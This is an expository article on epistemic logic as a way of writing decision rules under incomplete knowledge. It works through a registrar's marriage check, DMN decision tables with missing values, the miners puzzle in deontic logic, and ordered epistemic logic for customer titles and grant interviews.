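# Modelling decisions under incomplete knowledge with epistemic logic

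## Knowledge as a set of possible situations

Epistemic logic is the logic of knowledge and belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) traces its modern form to work by G.H. von Wright in 1951 and to Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*. Computer scientists and economists have since adopted much of it. It can also be used to describe how an agent should decide when some of the facts are missing. Decision theory addresses the same problem with tables of scores and, where available, probabilities.

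A registrar has to decide whether a person may marry. In most countries, people may marry if they are old enough and not already married. This person is old enough, and the file shows that their only marriage has ended, but the page showing how it ended is missing. The person is therefore either divorced or widowed. The registrar cannot record which, but can still approve the marriage because divorced and widowed people may both marry. A simpler version of this example appears in *An epistemic logic for modeling decisions in the context of incomplete knowledge* (Marković, Vandevelde and colleagues, 2023), a paper on how to write decision rules for agents who lack some of the facts.

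A *world* is one complete way the relevant facts could be. If marital status is the only fact that matters, there are four worlds: single, married, divorced and widowed. An *option* is an action the agent can choose, here permitting or refusing the marriage. The *knowledge state* is the set of worlds the agent cannot rule out, which for this registrar is {divorced, widowed}. If the set contains only one world, the agent has complete knowledge, and if it contains every world, the agent has none. An empty set means that the information contradicts itself, as when a file lists the same person as both never married and widowed.

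Deciding which features are "relevant" in the definition of a world requires judgement. Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory*, counts a feature as relevant if the choice is sensitive to it, and notes that a description that is too sparse omits something the decision depends on, while one that is too rich takes more effort than the decision warrants. The registrar can ignore the person's height, but must add age back to the description as soon as there is any doubt about it.

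The registrar's decision is easy because the same option is best in both worlds of the knowledge state. In other cases, the best option differs between worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Zoe, who would like to feed the hens but will do so only if there is no dog in the yard. She cannot see the yard, but she can hear a hen clucking. The dog never barks, so her knowledge state contains a world with a hen and a dog and a world with a hen and no dog. She wants to feed the hens in the world without the dog and stay away in the other, but she cannot tell which one she is in.

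### Certainty, risk and ignorance

Zoe might do better if she knew how often the dog is out. Decision theorists sort choices by how much such information the agent has. Under *certainty* the knowledge state contains one world. Under *risk* it contains several, and the agent has probabilities for them. Under *ignorance* it also contains several, but the agent has no probabilities for them.

In a table from Hansson's *Decision Theory* (1994), carrying an umbrella has a utility (a number for how good an option is in a world) of 15 whether or not it rains. Leaving it at home has a utility of 0 if it rains and 18 if it stays dry. With a one-in-ten chance of rain, the probability-weighted average for leaving it at home is 0.9 × 18 = 16.2, which is higher than 15. With an even chance of rain, the average drops to 9, so carrying the umbrella is better. The two options are equally good when the chance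 of rain is one in six. Without a probability of rain, the utilities alone don't determine the choice, and the agent needs another criterion, such as choosing the option whose worst outcome is best.

The registrar's case does not fit these categories neatly. Under Luce and Raiffa's 1957 textbook definition, which Hansson quotes, an agent acts under certainty if each action leads, as far as the agent knows, to one specific outcome. The registrar meets this definition, since permission leads to a lawful marriage in both worlds. But if certainty requires that only one world remain possible, the registrar does not have it, since two remain. The decision is the same whether or not anyone could put a probability on "widowed".

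Writers use "uncertainty" for different degrees of knowledge about probabilities. Luce and Raiffa used it for cases where the probabilities are completely unknown or not even meaningful. Hansson uses it for partial knowledge of the probabilities, and "ignorance" for having none. Bradley uses it where the agent can at least judge how probable the outcomes are, and remarks that expositors draw these distinctions differently. The textbook chapter *Decisions under Ignorance* notes that some people treat "decision under uncertainty" as a synonym for decision under ignorance, which it defines as a choice where the agent knows the options and their possible outcomes but cannot assign any probabilities. Its example is a diner in a new bistro who is choosing between a hamburger and monkfish, and has no idea how likely it is that the chef can cook monkfish.

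Having no probabilities is different from treating all worlds as equally likely. Giang (2012) explains why in *Dynamic consistency and decision making under vacuous belief*. Someone with no information should find all the worlds equally plausible, and should not change their view of an event when the possibilities around it are listed differently. No single probability function can meet both demands. If probability is spread evenly over single, married, divorced and widowed, "married" gets a quarter. If the other three statuses are merged into "not married" and probability is spread evenly again, "married" gets a half, though nobody has learned anything. A bare set of worlds avoids this problem because it has no probabilities to change when the possibilities are regrouped.

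Some philosophers doubt that the problem arises at all. Schwarz, in *Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance*, thinks an agent can always assign probabilities to the worlds, at least vague or indeterminate ones. How much this threatens the notion of ignorance depends on how vague the probabilities may be. Giang's first example of a state of total ignorance is the set of all probability functions over the worlds, and an agent whose probabilities are that indeterminate is in the same position as an agent who has none. If the objection is that real people always have more information than that, this claim about people is fairly plausible for the diner. It is harder to see what information the registrar would use to judge how likely it is that this particular file once held a death certificate.

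### The knowledge operator

K[p] means "the agent knows that p". It is true when p holds in every world of the knowledge state, and false otherwise. In the knowledge state {divorced, widowed}, "not married" holds in both worlds, so K[not married] is true. K[divorced] is false because "divorced" does not hold in the widowed world.

This slightly simplifies the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia, which starts from a relation linking each world to those the agent could not tell apart from it. The links run both ways, and if one world is linked to a second and the second to a third, then the first is also linked to the third. The links therefore sort the worlds into separate groups, and the knowledge state is the group that contains the actual world.

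Some properties of K follow directly. Knowledge implies truth, because the actual world is in the knowledge state and so whatever holds throughout the knowledge state holds in the actual world. If the registrar's file is a forgery and the person is still married, the registrar believed that they were free to marry but did not know it. Agents also know what they know. The registrar has the same knowledge state whether the person is divorced or widowed, so K[not married] is true in both worlds, and the registrar therefore knows that it is true. By the same reasoning, agents know what they do not know. K[divorced] is false in both worlds, so the registrar knows that they do not know whether the person is divorced. Logicians call the system with all these properties S5.

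S5 is an idealisation, and not everyone accepts it for human knowledge. According to an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic*, Hintikka chose a weaker system, S4, which omits the principle that agents know what they do not know, while S5 is assumed by Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi, whose 1995 book helped to bring the subject into computer science. The principle fails for people in cases like the forged file, where the registrar does not know that the person is unmarried and is unaware of not knowing it. It causes few problems for a rule that uses a fixed body of data, since one can check whether the data settle a question.

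With such a rule, the link between knowledge and truth needs attention. Marković and colleagues allow any set of worlds to be a knowledge state, even one that leaves out the actual world. Their K tests what follows from the information a user has supplied. This is in keeping with the logic they build on, ordered epistemic logic, in which every K refers to some other body of statements and means that something is known according to that body (Marković and Denecker, 2024). If the user enters a falsehood, the rule will treat it as knowledge.

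The definition of K also implies that agents know everything that follows from what they know, however long the proof, though no real person does. Schwering's lecture slides *Reasoning about (Lack of) Knowledge* give a simple example. Suppose all you know is "p or q or r" and "p or q or not r". Since r is either true or false, "p or q" follows, so K[p or q] is true. The older encyclopedia entry reports that a common way around this problem is to read K as implicit knowledge, meaning whatever follows from the agent's information, whether or not the agent has worked it out. That reading suits the registrar's office well, because if two documents in the file together imply that the person is unmarried, the permission should not depend on whether a clerk has made the inference.

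### Knowing that, knowing which and not knowing

Schwering's example also shows why K is useful. Suppose you know that p or q is true, but not which. With K, you can write this as K[p or q], and not-K[p], and not-K[q]. Ordinary logic has no formula for it. "p or q, and not p, and not q" is a contradiction, because "not p" means that p is false, not that you don't know p. Such incomplete knowledge also affects decisions. Schwering observes that if you know your opponent holds the ace of spades or the ace of hearts, but not which, you need a strategy that wins in either case.

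So K[p or q] is weaker than "K[p] or K[q]". Likewise, not-K[p] is weaker than K[not-p], because someone can fail to know that something is true without knowing that it is false. Four of the registrar's possible knowledge states distinguish these formulas.

| Knowledge state | K[divorced or widowed] | K[divorced] or K[widowed] | not-K[married] | K[not married] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {divorced} | true | true | true | true |
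| {divorced, widowed} | true | false | true | true |
| {married, divorced} | false | false | true | false |
| {married} | false | false | false | false |

Each column would give the registrar a different rule. A registrar who permits a marriage only on "K[divorced] or K[widowed]" turns away the person with the missing page. One who permits it on not-K[married] lets the person in the third row marry, even though the file leaves open whether their divorce went through. The law requires K[not married]. The first column gives the same results as K[not married] in these four rows, but it would wrongly turn away a person whom the registrar knows to be single.

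An agent knows *whether* p if the agent knows that p or knows that not-p. The survey *Beyond knowing that* (2016) mentions that the preconditions of actions take this form in many logic puzzles. The registrar does not know whether the person is divorced or whether they are widowed, but does know whether they are married, which is enough.

New information shrinks the knowledge state. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* describes the simplest case, a truthful public announcement, as the removal of every world in which the announcement is false. If the former spouse's death certificate turns up, "divorced" is removed and {widowed} remains. K[not married] stays true, because a statement about the person that holds in every world of a set also holds in every world of a smaller set contained in it. Not-K[widowed] becomes false, so a decision that rests on not knowing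 something can lapse when the agent learns more.

### How many knowledge states there are

Each world is either in the knowledge state or out of it, so n worlds give 2ⁿ sets, or 2ⁿ − 1 without the empty set. The four marital statuses therefore give 15 possible knowledge states. Seven of these contain only unmarried statuses, so the registrar can permit the marriage. In one, {married}, the registrar must refuse. The other seven contain "married" and at least one other status, so the registrar does not know whether the marriage is allowed.

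If the person's age is also in doubt, each status has one version in which the person is old enough and one in which they are too young, which gives eight worlds and 255 knowledge states. The marriage is allowed in three worlds, so seven knowledge states settle the case in the person's favour. It is forbidden in the other five, so 31 settle it against them, including the one in which the registrar knows only that the person is too young. The remaining 217 leave the case open.

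A form with one field for status and one for age can record only 45 of the 255 knowledge states, because there are 15 ways to narrow down the status and three to narrow down the age. In the rest, the possible ages depend on the status. Suppose the register contains a widowed father and his single, under-age son with the same name, and the application does not show which of them applied. "Single or widowed, age unknown" is true, but it loses information because it also allows for a single adult or a widowed child. With ten yes-or-no facts there are 1,024 worlds and more than 10³⁰⁰ knowledge states, too many to write a rule for each.

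### Where the knowledge belongs

Marković and colleagues complain that decision theory leaves the agent's knowledge implicit, as part of the utility function, although decisions depend on it. They want K in the conditions of the rules. *Revisiting Epistemic Specifications* (2011) recounts how Michael Gelfond had earlier made a similar change to logic programs, which are sets of if-then rules that a computer can run, by adding a modal operator to represent incomplete information correctly. A decision theorist can reply that the set of worlds over which the options are scored already represents the agent's knowledge. In Hansson's account, what the agent knows is background information and only the unknown factors become columns of the table, so a registrar who knows that the person is not married works with a table that has no column for "married". Marković and colleagues' own formula for optimisation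 supports the reply on this point, since it scores each option over exactly the worlds in the knowledge state.

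## What goes wrong when rules mention only the facts

Marković and colleagues think that business software handles missing knowledge even worse than decision theory does, because its usual notation, DMN (Decision Model and Notation), gives rule-writers no way to state that something is unknown. DMN is a standard from the Object Management Group, an industry consortium. It centres on the *decision table*, in which each row is a rule that leads from input values to a decision. People with no training in logic can read and write these tables, which helps to explain their popularity.

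### Decision tables

In August 2016 the Decision Management Community, a group of practitioners who set each other modelling problems, posted a challenge to generate a proper greeting for every customer, including those with incomplete records. Part of the task is choosing a title, which takes only three rows of a decision table when the record is complete.

| U | Gender | Marital status | Title |
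|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Male | – | Mr |
| 2 | Female | Single | Ms |
| 3 | Female | Married | Mrs |

A dash means that the value does not matter. The U in the corner is the *hit policy*, which determines what happens when several rows match the same input. U stands for "unique", so only one row may match, and an overlap is an error. *Decision Model and Notation (DMN)*, Apache KIE's documentation for an open-source engine that runs such tables, explains the alternatives with a seller who gives one discount to students and another to military personnel. For a customer who is both, the policy "first" applies the row that is higher in the table, and "collect sum" adds the two discounts.

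Every entry in the title table is an *objective condition*, a condition about the facts themselves. Row 2 requires the customer to be female and single, but it does not require anyone to know this. When records are complete, this makes no difference. The challenge allows two genders and two marital statuses, so there are four possible worlds, and exactly one row matches in each.

Only four of the 15 knowledge states contain a single world, but some of the others cause no trouble. If the record shows a man but not his marital status, he is Mr either way because of the dash in row 1. But a woman of unknown marital status could be Ms or Mrs, and a single person of unknown gender could be Mr or Ms. In *Solving “Greeting a Customer with Unknown Data” Challenge with Epistemic DMN*, Marković and Denecker specify that the software should write "Ms" to a woman whose marital status is unknown and "Customer"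 to anyone whose gender is unknown. Both are ordinary business rules, but their conditions are about the record, whereas those in the three rows above are about the person.

### Three repairs

The simplest way to patch a table like this is to add a default, a decision the software returns when no row matches. A single default cannot be both "Ms" and "Customer", so it gets at least one of the two cases wrong.

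A default can also give the same output when data is missing as when no rule applies. The Apache KIE documentation includes a table for rebooking passengers after a cancelled flight. Its five rows list the cases in which one passenger has priority over another, such as gold status over silver, and the default is "false". That is correct when the software checks whether a silver passenger has priority over a gold one. But if the gold passenger's status is missing and the engine treats a missing value as matching nothing, the answer is "false" whichever passenger is checked for priority over the other. The output therefore doesn't show whether a passenger has a lower status or no recorded status.

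A rule-writer can get further by ordering the rows under the "first" policy, so that male gives Mr, female and married gives Mrs, any other female gives Ms, and anyone left over is "Customer". This produces every title in the specification, but only if the engine counts a test on a missing value as failed. "Female" in such a table then means that the record shows the customer to be female, not that she is female. The rule-writer has written conditions about knowledge without any notation for them.

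Another repair is to compute the decision in every world of the knowledge state and accept it if all the answers agree. Marković and Denecker call such decisions "safe". The registrar who can approve a marriage without knowing whether the applicant is divorced or widowed reasons this way. This method also handles much of the greeting problem. In the challenge, morning lasts until 11 o'clock in summer and until noon in winter, so a customer whose local time is between 8 and 10 gets "Good Morning" even if the software does not know which season applies.

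The agreement check is much less useful for titles. Of the 11 knowledge states with more than one world, it settles only the one for a man of unknown marital status. In the other ten, two or more titles remain. According to Marković and colleagues, some commercial tools, including Camunda and Signavio, then list all the possible decisions, which leaves someone else to choose. The check can never produce "Customer", because that title is not right in any world. It is right only when the person choosing the title does not know which world is actual.

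Combining the two repairs helps a little. If the local time is known only to be between 9 and 13 o'clock, both morning and afternoon greetings are possible, and the specification requires a plain "Hello". An agreement check with "Hello" as the default produces this. The same combination fails for titles because it gives the same output for every disagreement. To distinguish "Ms or Mrs" from "Mr or Ms", a rule would have to test which titles are still possible, which is a condition on knowledge.

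The remaining repair is to add "unknown" to the values a field can take. Jacob Feldman's solution for the OpenRules system, which in 2024 was still the only one submitted, does this. A row for "female, unknown" can then give "Ms" and a row for "unknown" gender can give "Customer", which solves the problem with titles.

The new value means that nothing is known, but people often know something. The hours from 0 to 23 form 300 ranges of consecutive hours, and a field that accepts an exact hour or "unknown" can record only 25 of them. It cannot record "between 9 and 13", for example. One could add a value for each range, but then every row that compares times would need to specify how to treat each of those values.

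Facts that link two fields cause a similar problem. *On the Semantics of "null" in DMN* (Marković, Vandevelde and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a company that knows all its female customers are married. An unmarried customer must therefore be a man and should be addressed as "Mr". Neither the gender field nor the marital status field can record this link.

Adding "unknown" also changes what the field means, because "marital status" now sometimes describes the file instead of the person. Suppose the registrar's software has a row that permits a marriage when the status is "not married". The value "unknown" is different from "married", so the condition holds and the software approves anyone whose status is unknown. In the notation of the previous section, the rule-writer wanted K[not married] but got not-K[married]. Every rule that mentions the field needs a check for this, and it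 is easy to forget one.

Marković and Denecker compared their epistemic system with four that practitioners often use for such challenges: Corticon, OpenRules, standard DMN and cDMN, an extension of DMN from their own university. By their assessment, only theirs could derive decisions when inputs are missing. They also wrote the criteria, so the result mainly confirms that the other systems had a different purpose. They describe their system as a proof of concept and OpenRules as the more mature product.

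### Unknown and non-existent values

A blank field can also mean that there is nothing to record. Marković and Denecker extend the challenge with a company that advertises a new graphics card. Some customers have a computer without a separate card, so there are four situations to distinguish.

| What the company knows | Message |
|---|---|
| The customer has a card, and which one | Advertisement with a comparison of the two cards |
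| The customer has a card, but not which one | Advertisement with a form for comparing cards |
| The customer has no card | Advertisement with a discount |
| Not whether the customer has a card | A poll asking which card they have, if any |

A blank could stand for any of the last three rows. If the software treats it as "no card", people who already have a card get the discount. If it treats it as "some card, type unknown", people without a card get a form they cannot fill in.

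Sets of worlds distinguish "no card" from "unknown" without special treatment, because "no card" is one more way the facts could be and "unknown" is a set with more than one member. Marković and Denecker's example has four models of card, so with "no card" there are five worlds and 31 knowledge states. In four of these states the company knows which card the customer has, in 11 it knows that there is a card but not which, in one it knows that there is none, and in 15 it does not know whether there is one.

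DMN has a value called null, but the standard does not settle which of these it means. According to Marković, Vandevelde and colleagues, the standard uses null when no row of a table matches. For instance, a table that gives "yes" below 10 and "no" above 10 returns null for exactly 10. The standard also uses null for the results of invalid arithmetic, but it does not specify how to treat null as an input. Vendors handle null inputs in different ways, so the same table can behave differently on different engines.

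Apache KIE's current documentation still describes some of these uses, where null represents invalid numbers and is also a third truth value next to true and false. This third value cannot replace K as a way to represent ignorance. The registrar knows that the applicant is divorced or widowed, but not which, so "divorced" and "widowed" are both null. In the usual three-valued logic, "divorced or widowed" is then null too, even though the registrar knows it is true. Changing the rule for "or" would not help. If the file also left open that the applicant was single, both parts would still be null, but the whole statement really would be unknown. The answer depends on which worlds remain possible, which the truth values of the parts do not determine.

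Two papers from 2026 show why it matters to distinguish kinds of missing information. *A decision-support system applied to Law* (Bouche-Pillon, Zarate and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks whether police forces may share or process personal data under EU law. For each legal article, one rule tests whether the article applies and another tests whether the case complies with it. If no article applies, the program reports that the case lies outside the regulations. If articles apply but the case satisfies none of the compliance rules, the program labels it "indecisive", finds the rules that came closest to being satisfied, and asks the user about the conditions that failed. If the satisfied rules contradict each other, it reports the conflict, since the likely cause is a mistake in the rules or a missing exception.

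Even here, a default can hide the fact that information is missing. Article 10 of the EU's Law Enforcement Directive allows the processing of sensitive data, such as health records, only where strictly necessary and under further conditions. Bouche-Pillon and colleagues encode this as a general prohibition plus a permission that overrides it. If a user forgets to enter that the processing is strictly necessary, the permission doesn't apply and the prohibition stands. Because one rule is satisfied, the program treats the case as decided and doesn't ask for the missing fact. This may be the right result for a police force that has to justify its use of such data, but the user would still benefit from learning that one more fact might change it.

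In the other paper, *Generated Context versus Governed State*, Pissarra and Souza (2026) argue that "unknown", "negative", "not measured", "not documented" and "unavailable" mean different things in medical records. They use allergies as an example. Perhaps nobody asked the patient, or the patient reported having none, or a test came back negative, or the list is at another hospital whose records the doctor cannot open. Each case calls for a different action, so software that prints "no known allergies" for all four removes a distinction that matters for safety. The paper is conceptual, reports no empirical results, and comes from a company that sells infrastructure for clinical records. The example does not depend on such results, however, and it raises a difficulty for knowledge states too. If the worlds are just "allergic" and "not allergic", then "nobody asked" and "the list is elsewhere"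 give the same knowledge state, with both worlds in it. Distinguishing them requires worlds that also include facts about the records, such as whether another hospital holds a list.

### The miners problem

"Customer" is not the right title in any of the possible worlds, but it is the right choice for someone who cannot tell them apart. Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010), in *Ifs and Oughts*, discuss a more dramatic example of the same pattern, which they took from an unpublished paper by Derek Parfit, who credited a 1980 book by Donald Regan. Ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and the rescuers do not know which. Flood water is coming, and there are enough sandbags to block only one shaft. Blocking a shaft sends all the water into the other. If the rescuers block neither, both shafts fill halfway and only the lowest miner drowns.

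| Action | Miners in A | Miners in B |
|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 saved | 0 saved |
| Block B | 0 saved | 10 saved |
| Block neither | 9 saved | 9 saved |

Kolodny and MacFarlane take it as obvious that the rescuers ought to block neither shaft, and they expect almost every moral theory to agree. The formal system in Cignarale's *From Actions to Obligations* (2026) gives the same result. It combines a logic of knowledge with expected value, so that an agent ought to take the action with the highest average value over the worlds they cannot tell apart. If the value of an outcome is the number of survivors, blocking either shaft averages 5 and blocking neither averages 9. The average assumes that the two worlds are equally likely, which goes beyond what the rescuers know. Maximin, which selects the option with the best worst outcome, favours blocking neither without that assumption.

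But two other statements also seem true: if the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A, and if the miners are in B, the rescuers ought to block B. The miners are certainly in one or the other. In the first case the rescuers ought to block A, and in the second they ought to block B. So either they ought to block A or they ought to block B, which contradicts the claim that they ought to block neither.

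A shorter version of the argument is even stranger. The rescuers ought to block neither shaft, so it is not the case that they ought to block A. If the miners were in A, they ought to block A. Therefore the miners are not in A. The same argument would show that they are not in B either, but nobody can find out where the miners are by thinking about what the rescuers should do.

The reasoning misleads because what the rescuers ought to do depends on what they know, and supposing that the miners are in A does not give the rescuers that knowledge. It looks sound because it resembles a good way of arguing from cases. Adding knowledge conditions removes the problem by changing the rules to "if K[in A], block A" and "if K[in B], block B". Neither rule applies, because the rescuers know only that the miners are in one shaft or the other. Blocking neither shaft then needs its own rule, for rescuers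 who do not know which shaft the miners are in. Listing the best action in each world would never produce that rule, because in each world one of the other actions saves more people.

### What philosophers have made of it

*Objectivists* would not solve the puzzle by changing the conditions. They say that people ought to do whatever is best in light of all the facts, known or not. On this view the rescuers ought to block whichever shaft the miners are in, and the claim that they ought to block neither is false. But it is hard to see how anyone could act on this view without knowing all the facts. G.E. Moore's answer was that people can be justified in doing what is probably best even if it turns out not to be. But the rescuers know for certain that leaving both shafts open is not the best action in light of all the facts, so Moore's answer gives them no reason to do it.

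*Subjectivists* say that people ought to do whatever is best given what they know. They reject the two conditionals and keep only the weaker knowledge rules above, such as "if we know that the miners are in A, we ought to block A". Kolodny and MacFarlane object that the original conditionals sound true to anyone thinking about the problem, and that subjectivism cannot explain advice. Suppose someone who knows where the miners are tells the rescuers, "No, you ought to block A." If "ought" depends only on what the rescuers know, this advice is false, yet it seems right, and the adviser seems to be disagreeing with them.

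Giving "ought" two senses, one for the facts and one for the agent's information, would remove the contradiction, but it would also remove the disagreement with the adviser, since the agent and the adviser would be talking about different things. Kolodny and MacFarlane add a case in which two senses are not enough. Another adviser does not know where the miners are but understands the water better, and sees that blocking A will save nine miners wherever they are, whereas blocking B or neither could kill all ten. This adviser says, "You ought to block A." Blocking A is not the best action given all the facts, since another action would save all ten, and it is not the best given the rescuers' own information. This "ought" needs a third sense, and further cases would need more. One could instead say that whose information counts depends on the context, but Kolodny and MacFarlane think this either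 leaves people talking past each other or leads back to one of the earlier views.

Other proposals change the logical form of the conditionals. If "ought" applies to the whole sentence, as in "it ought to be that, if the miners are in A, we block A", the original argument no longer works. But a stronger version still works on a common account, where what ought to happen is what happens in all the best worlds that remain possible. In the best worlds where the miners are in A, the rescuers block A, and in the best worlds where the miners are in B, they block B. The miners are in A or B in every possible world, so the rescuers block a shaft in all the best worlds, and therefore ought to block one. Treating "if … ought" as an indivisible expression stops this argument too. But languages everywhere seem to build such sentences from a word for "if" and a word for "ought", which would be a remarkable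 coincidence if the combination were an idiom.

Kolodny and MacFarlane's own solution is to give up *modus ponens*, the rule that takes us from "if p, then q" and "p" to "q". They evaluate sentences at a world together with an information state, which is a set of worlds like the knowledge states here. Both "ought" and the ranking of worlds from better to worse depend on the information state. A world in which the rescuers leave both shafts open can be among the best when the information state includes both locations, and stop being among the best once it includes only A. To evaluate "if the miners are in A, we ought to block A", we move to an information state in which they are known to be in A. *Indicative Conditionals and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2017) contrasts this with ordinary updating. An update specifies how information changes, by removing worlds, while this conditional specifies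 the result, a state in which the "if" clause is known. So the conditional is true, and "the miners are in A" may be true, but "we ought to block A" is false because the rescuers' actual information state still includes both locations.

Most later writers have kept *modus ponens*, unlike Kolodny and MacFarlane. Charlow, in *Modus Ponens and the Logic of Dominance Reasoning*, reports a fairly broad consensus that the right notion of logical consequence lets one avoid abandoning it. On one such account, an argument is valid if anyone whose information establishes the premises must also accept the conclusion. Someone whose information establishes that the miners are in A should block A, so *modus ponens* survives. The argument from cases fails instead, because merely supposing that the miners are in A is different from having that information. Charlow nevertheless rejects *modus ponens* because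 of a new counterexample. The question remains open, and Caso (2026), in *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals*, returns to Kolodny and MacFarlane's two main claims, that "ought" is relative to a body of information and that *modus ponens* should fail for it.

Much of this dispute is about what English sentences mean, and someone writing rules for an agent doesn't have to settle all of it. The objection about advisers, for example, is a problem for a theory of the word "ought", but much less of one for a rule that the rescuers have to follow using only their own information. If an adviser tells the rescuers where the miners are and they have reason to believe it, their knowledge state changes and a different rule applies.

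## Decision rules that test what is known

A rule for the rescuers or the registrar assigns decisions to knowledge states. Marković and colleagues call any such assignment an *epistemic decision function*. It may be partial, leaving some knowledge states without a decision. An ordinary decision table is the special case that provides decisions only for knowledge states with a single world. The methods of decision theory that score every option and pick the best also fit the definition, because they take a set of worlds and return an option.

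A function qualifies even if its decisions are not sensible, for example if it gives the title "Mrs" exactly when nobody knows anything about the customer. If there are five titles, each of the 15 knowledge states in the greeting problem can get one of them or none, which makes 6¹⁵ functions, or about 470 billion. A business wants one of these, and its staff must be able to write it in a few lines, read it and change it later. This requires a language for rules with K in their conditions.

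### Knowledge according to whom

Marković and colleagues chose ordered epistemic logic. Kurt Konolige published a version of it in 1988, and a group at KU Leuven in Belgium arrived at it independently in 2010. Vlaeminck, Vennekens and colleagues then worked out its properties in *Ordered Epistemic Logic*.

The logic uses several *theories*, which are sets of logical statements, ordered so that some are lower than others. Each theory can contain the usual formulas built from "and", "or", "not", "every" and "some", as well as K[T][p], where T is any lower theory and p is a formula in T's language. A theory at the bottom has no lower theory to refer to, so it contains no K and is ordinary logic.

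A *model* of a theory is a world in which all its statements are true. K[T][p] is true when p holds in every model of T, and false otherwise. The models of T form a knowledge state, so K[T] is the K of the earlier sections with a label showing which body of information it tests. In the registrar's case, T is the file.

K ranges over all the models of T, including those that differ from the actual world. Suppose a customer is a single woman, but her record gives only her gender. If K ranged over only the models that match the facts, "single" would hold in all of them, and K[T][single] would be true even though nobody at the company knows her marital status. Vlaeminck and colleagues rule this out by letting the models differ on everything except a few symbols with a fixed meaning, such as names. Marković and colleagues' later definition is less clear on this point. It uses the models that "extend"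 the situation in which one evaluates the rule, and a fully specified world has no extension except itself. It therefore gives the intended result only if the starting situation leaves the customer's details open.

The order prevents a theory from referring to its own conclusions. *Logic programming and reasoning with incomplete information* (Gelfond 1994) allows such references. One of its examples, the rule "p, if p is not known", has no coherent reading. If p is not known, the rule establishes it, and if p is known, nothing supports it. Another example, the pair of rules "p, if q is not believable" and "q, if p is not believable", has two coherent readings, one with p and one with q, and no basis for choosing between them. Ordered epistemic logic cannot express either example, but each set of its theories determines exactly one knowledge state.

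The labels are useful when the information comes from different people. Vlaeminck and colleagues describe a hospital that assigns patients to rooms while a contractor refurbishes the building. The contractor has said that room 1 is available on Monday and that no room is available on Thursday, but has said nothing about room 1 on Tuesday. If the hospital adds these statements to its own scheduling rules and asks a program for a valid schedule, the program can assume that room 1 is free on Tuesday, because nothing contradicts this. The hospital can prevent this by adding a rule that a room counts as available only if K[contractor][available] holds. It could also accept some risk and allow up to two uncertain rooms a day.

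In the basic version of the logic, a higher theory inherits everything in the theories below it, so the higher theory has no models if two lower theories contradict each other. Vlaeminck and colleagues therefore add a "distributed" version in which a theory can refer to others without inheriting their contents. If one student database lists Ann as a member of a minority and another lists her as a non-member, a higher theory can contain the rule that the college interviews any student whose records conflict.

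### Evaluating one rule

Suppose that a company wants to use the title "Lady" for a woman whose marital status is unknown. The rule, with the arrow read as "if", is

title = Lady ← K[T][female] and not-K[T][single] and not-K[T][married].

The customer's record T contains only the statement that the customer is female. Two of the four worlds are models of T, one with a single woman and one with a married woman. "Female" holds in both, so K[T][female] is true. "Single" fails in the second, so K[T][single] is false and not-K[T][single] is true. "Married" fails in the first, so not-K[T][married] is also true. All three conditions hold, so the title is "Lady". If the customer then mentions her husband, T gains the statement that she is married and has only one model left. K[T][married] becomes true, so the rule no longer applies.

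The conditions have the same truth value in both worlds because they are about T as a whole. Rules without K would give a different title in each world.

### A table for all 15 knowledge states

Marković and colleagues add two rows to the three-row title table.

| A | Gender | Marital status | Title |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Male | – | Mr |
| 2 | Female | Single | Ms |
| 3 | Female | Married | Mrs |
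| 4 | Female | ¬K | Lady |
| 5 | ¬K | – | Customer |

The first three rows look the same as before, but each cell now has an implicit K around it. "Male" requires the company to know that the customer is male. Using a separate K for each cell doesn't change the meaning here, because the company knows "female and single" exactly when it knows "female" and knows "single". The symbol ¬K means that the company does not know the exact value. The A in the corner stands for the hit policy "any", under which several rows can match if they all give the same title.

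This table provides exactly one title for each knowledge state.

| What the company knows | Knowledge states | Row | Title |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer is a man | 3 | 1 | Mr |
| The customer is a single woman | 1 | 2 | Ms |
| The customer is a married woman | 1 | 3 | Mrs |
| The customer is a woman, but not whether she is married | 1 | 4 | Lady |
| Not whether the customer is a man or a woman | 9 | 5 | Customer |

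There are three knowledge states for a man because the company may know that he is single, know that he is married, or know neither. The nine states in the last line each combine one of the three non-empty sets of male worlds with one of the three non-empty sets of female worlds. If the record contradicts itself, T has no models, so every K statement is true because there is no counterexample. The first three rows then all match and give different titles, so the result is an error, which is appropriate.

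Background knowledge can be used without adding rows to the table. The company whose female customers are all married can add this fact to T, and row 1 then gives "Mr" to a single customer whose gender field is blank. *Semantic DMN*, by Calvanese, Dumas and colleagues, had already combined decision tables with background knowledge written in logic, because standard DMN assumes complete information and cannot use such knowledge. Marković and colleagues note that this group's translations of DMN do not handle missing values.

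Cells that list several values need care when converting an old table. Suppose the registrar's table permits a marriage when the status is "single, divorced, widowed". In DMN, the commas abbreviate three separate rows. With K added, the cell means "K[single] or K[divorced] or K[widowed]", which does not match the person with the missing page. Marković and colleagues therefore introduce a cell with "or" inside the K, which requires only K[single or divorced or widowed] and so permits the marriage.

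### Who gets an interview

*Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases* (Gelfond and Lifschitz, 1991) extends logic programs to handle incomplete information directly. Programs at the time had only one kind of negation, which meant that the program could not derive a statement. The paper adds a second kind, which means that the statement is false. One of its examples, a college that awards grants, has appeared in several later papers on rules about knowledge.

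In Gelfond's 1994 version, students are eligible if they have high marks, or if they have fair marks and belong to a minority. They are ineligible if their marks are neither fair nor high. The college interviews anyone whose eligibility these rules do not settle. Ann has fair marks, and the college does not know whether she belongs to a minority, so she gets an interview.

Mike is a harder case, because the college knows only that his marks are fair or high. The older kind of program represents this as two sets of beliefs. In one, Mike has high marks and is eligible. In the other, he has fair marks and the college does not know whether he belongs to a minority, so he gets an interview. When asked whether to interview Mike, the program returns "unknown", even though the college does not know whether he is eligible. This happens because the older negation is evaluated within one set of beliefs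 at a time. Gelfond replaced it with K, which covers all the sets. The college then interviews a student if neither K[eligible] nor K[ineligible] is true, so Mike gets an interview.

Marković and colleagues extend the example with an outcome for each complete case.

| Marks | Minority | Not minority |
|---|---|---|
| High | Approve | Approve |
| Fair | Approve | Interview |
| Low | Reject | Reject |

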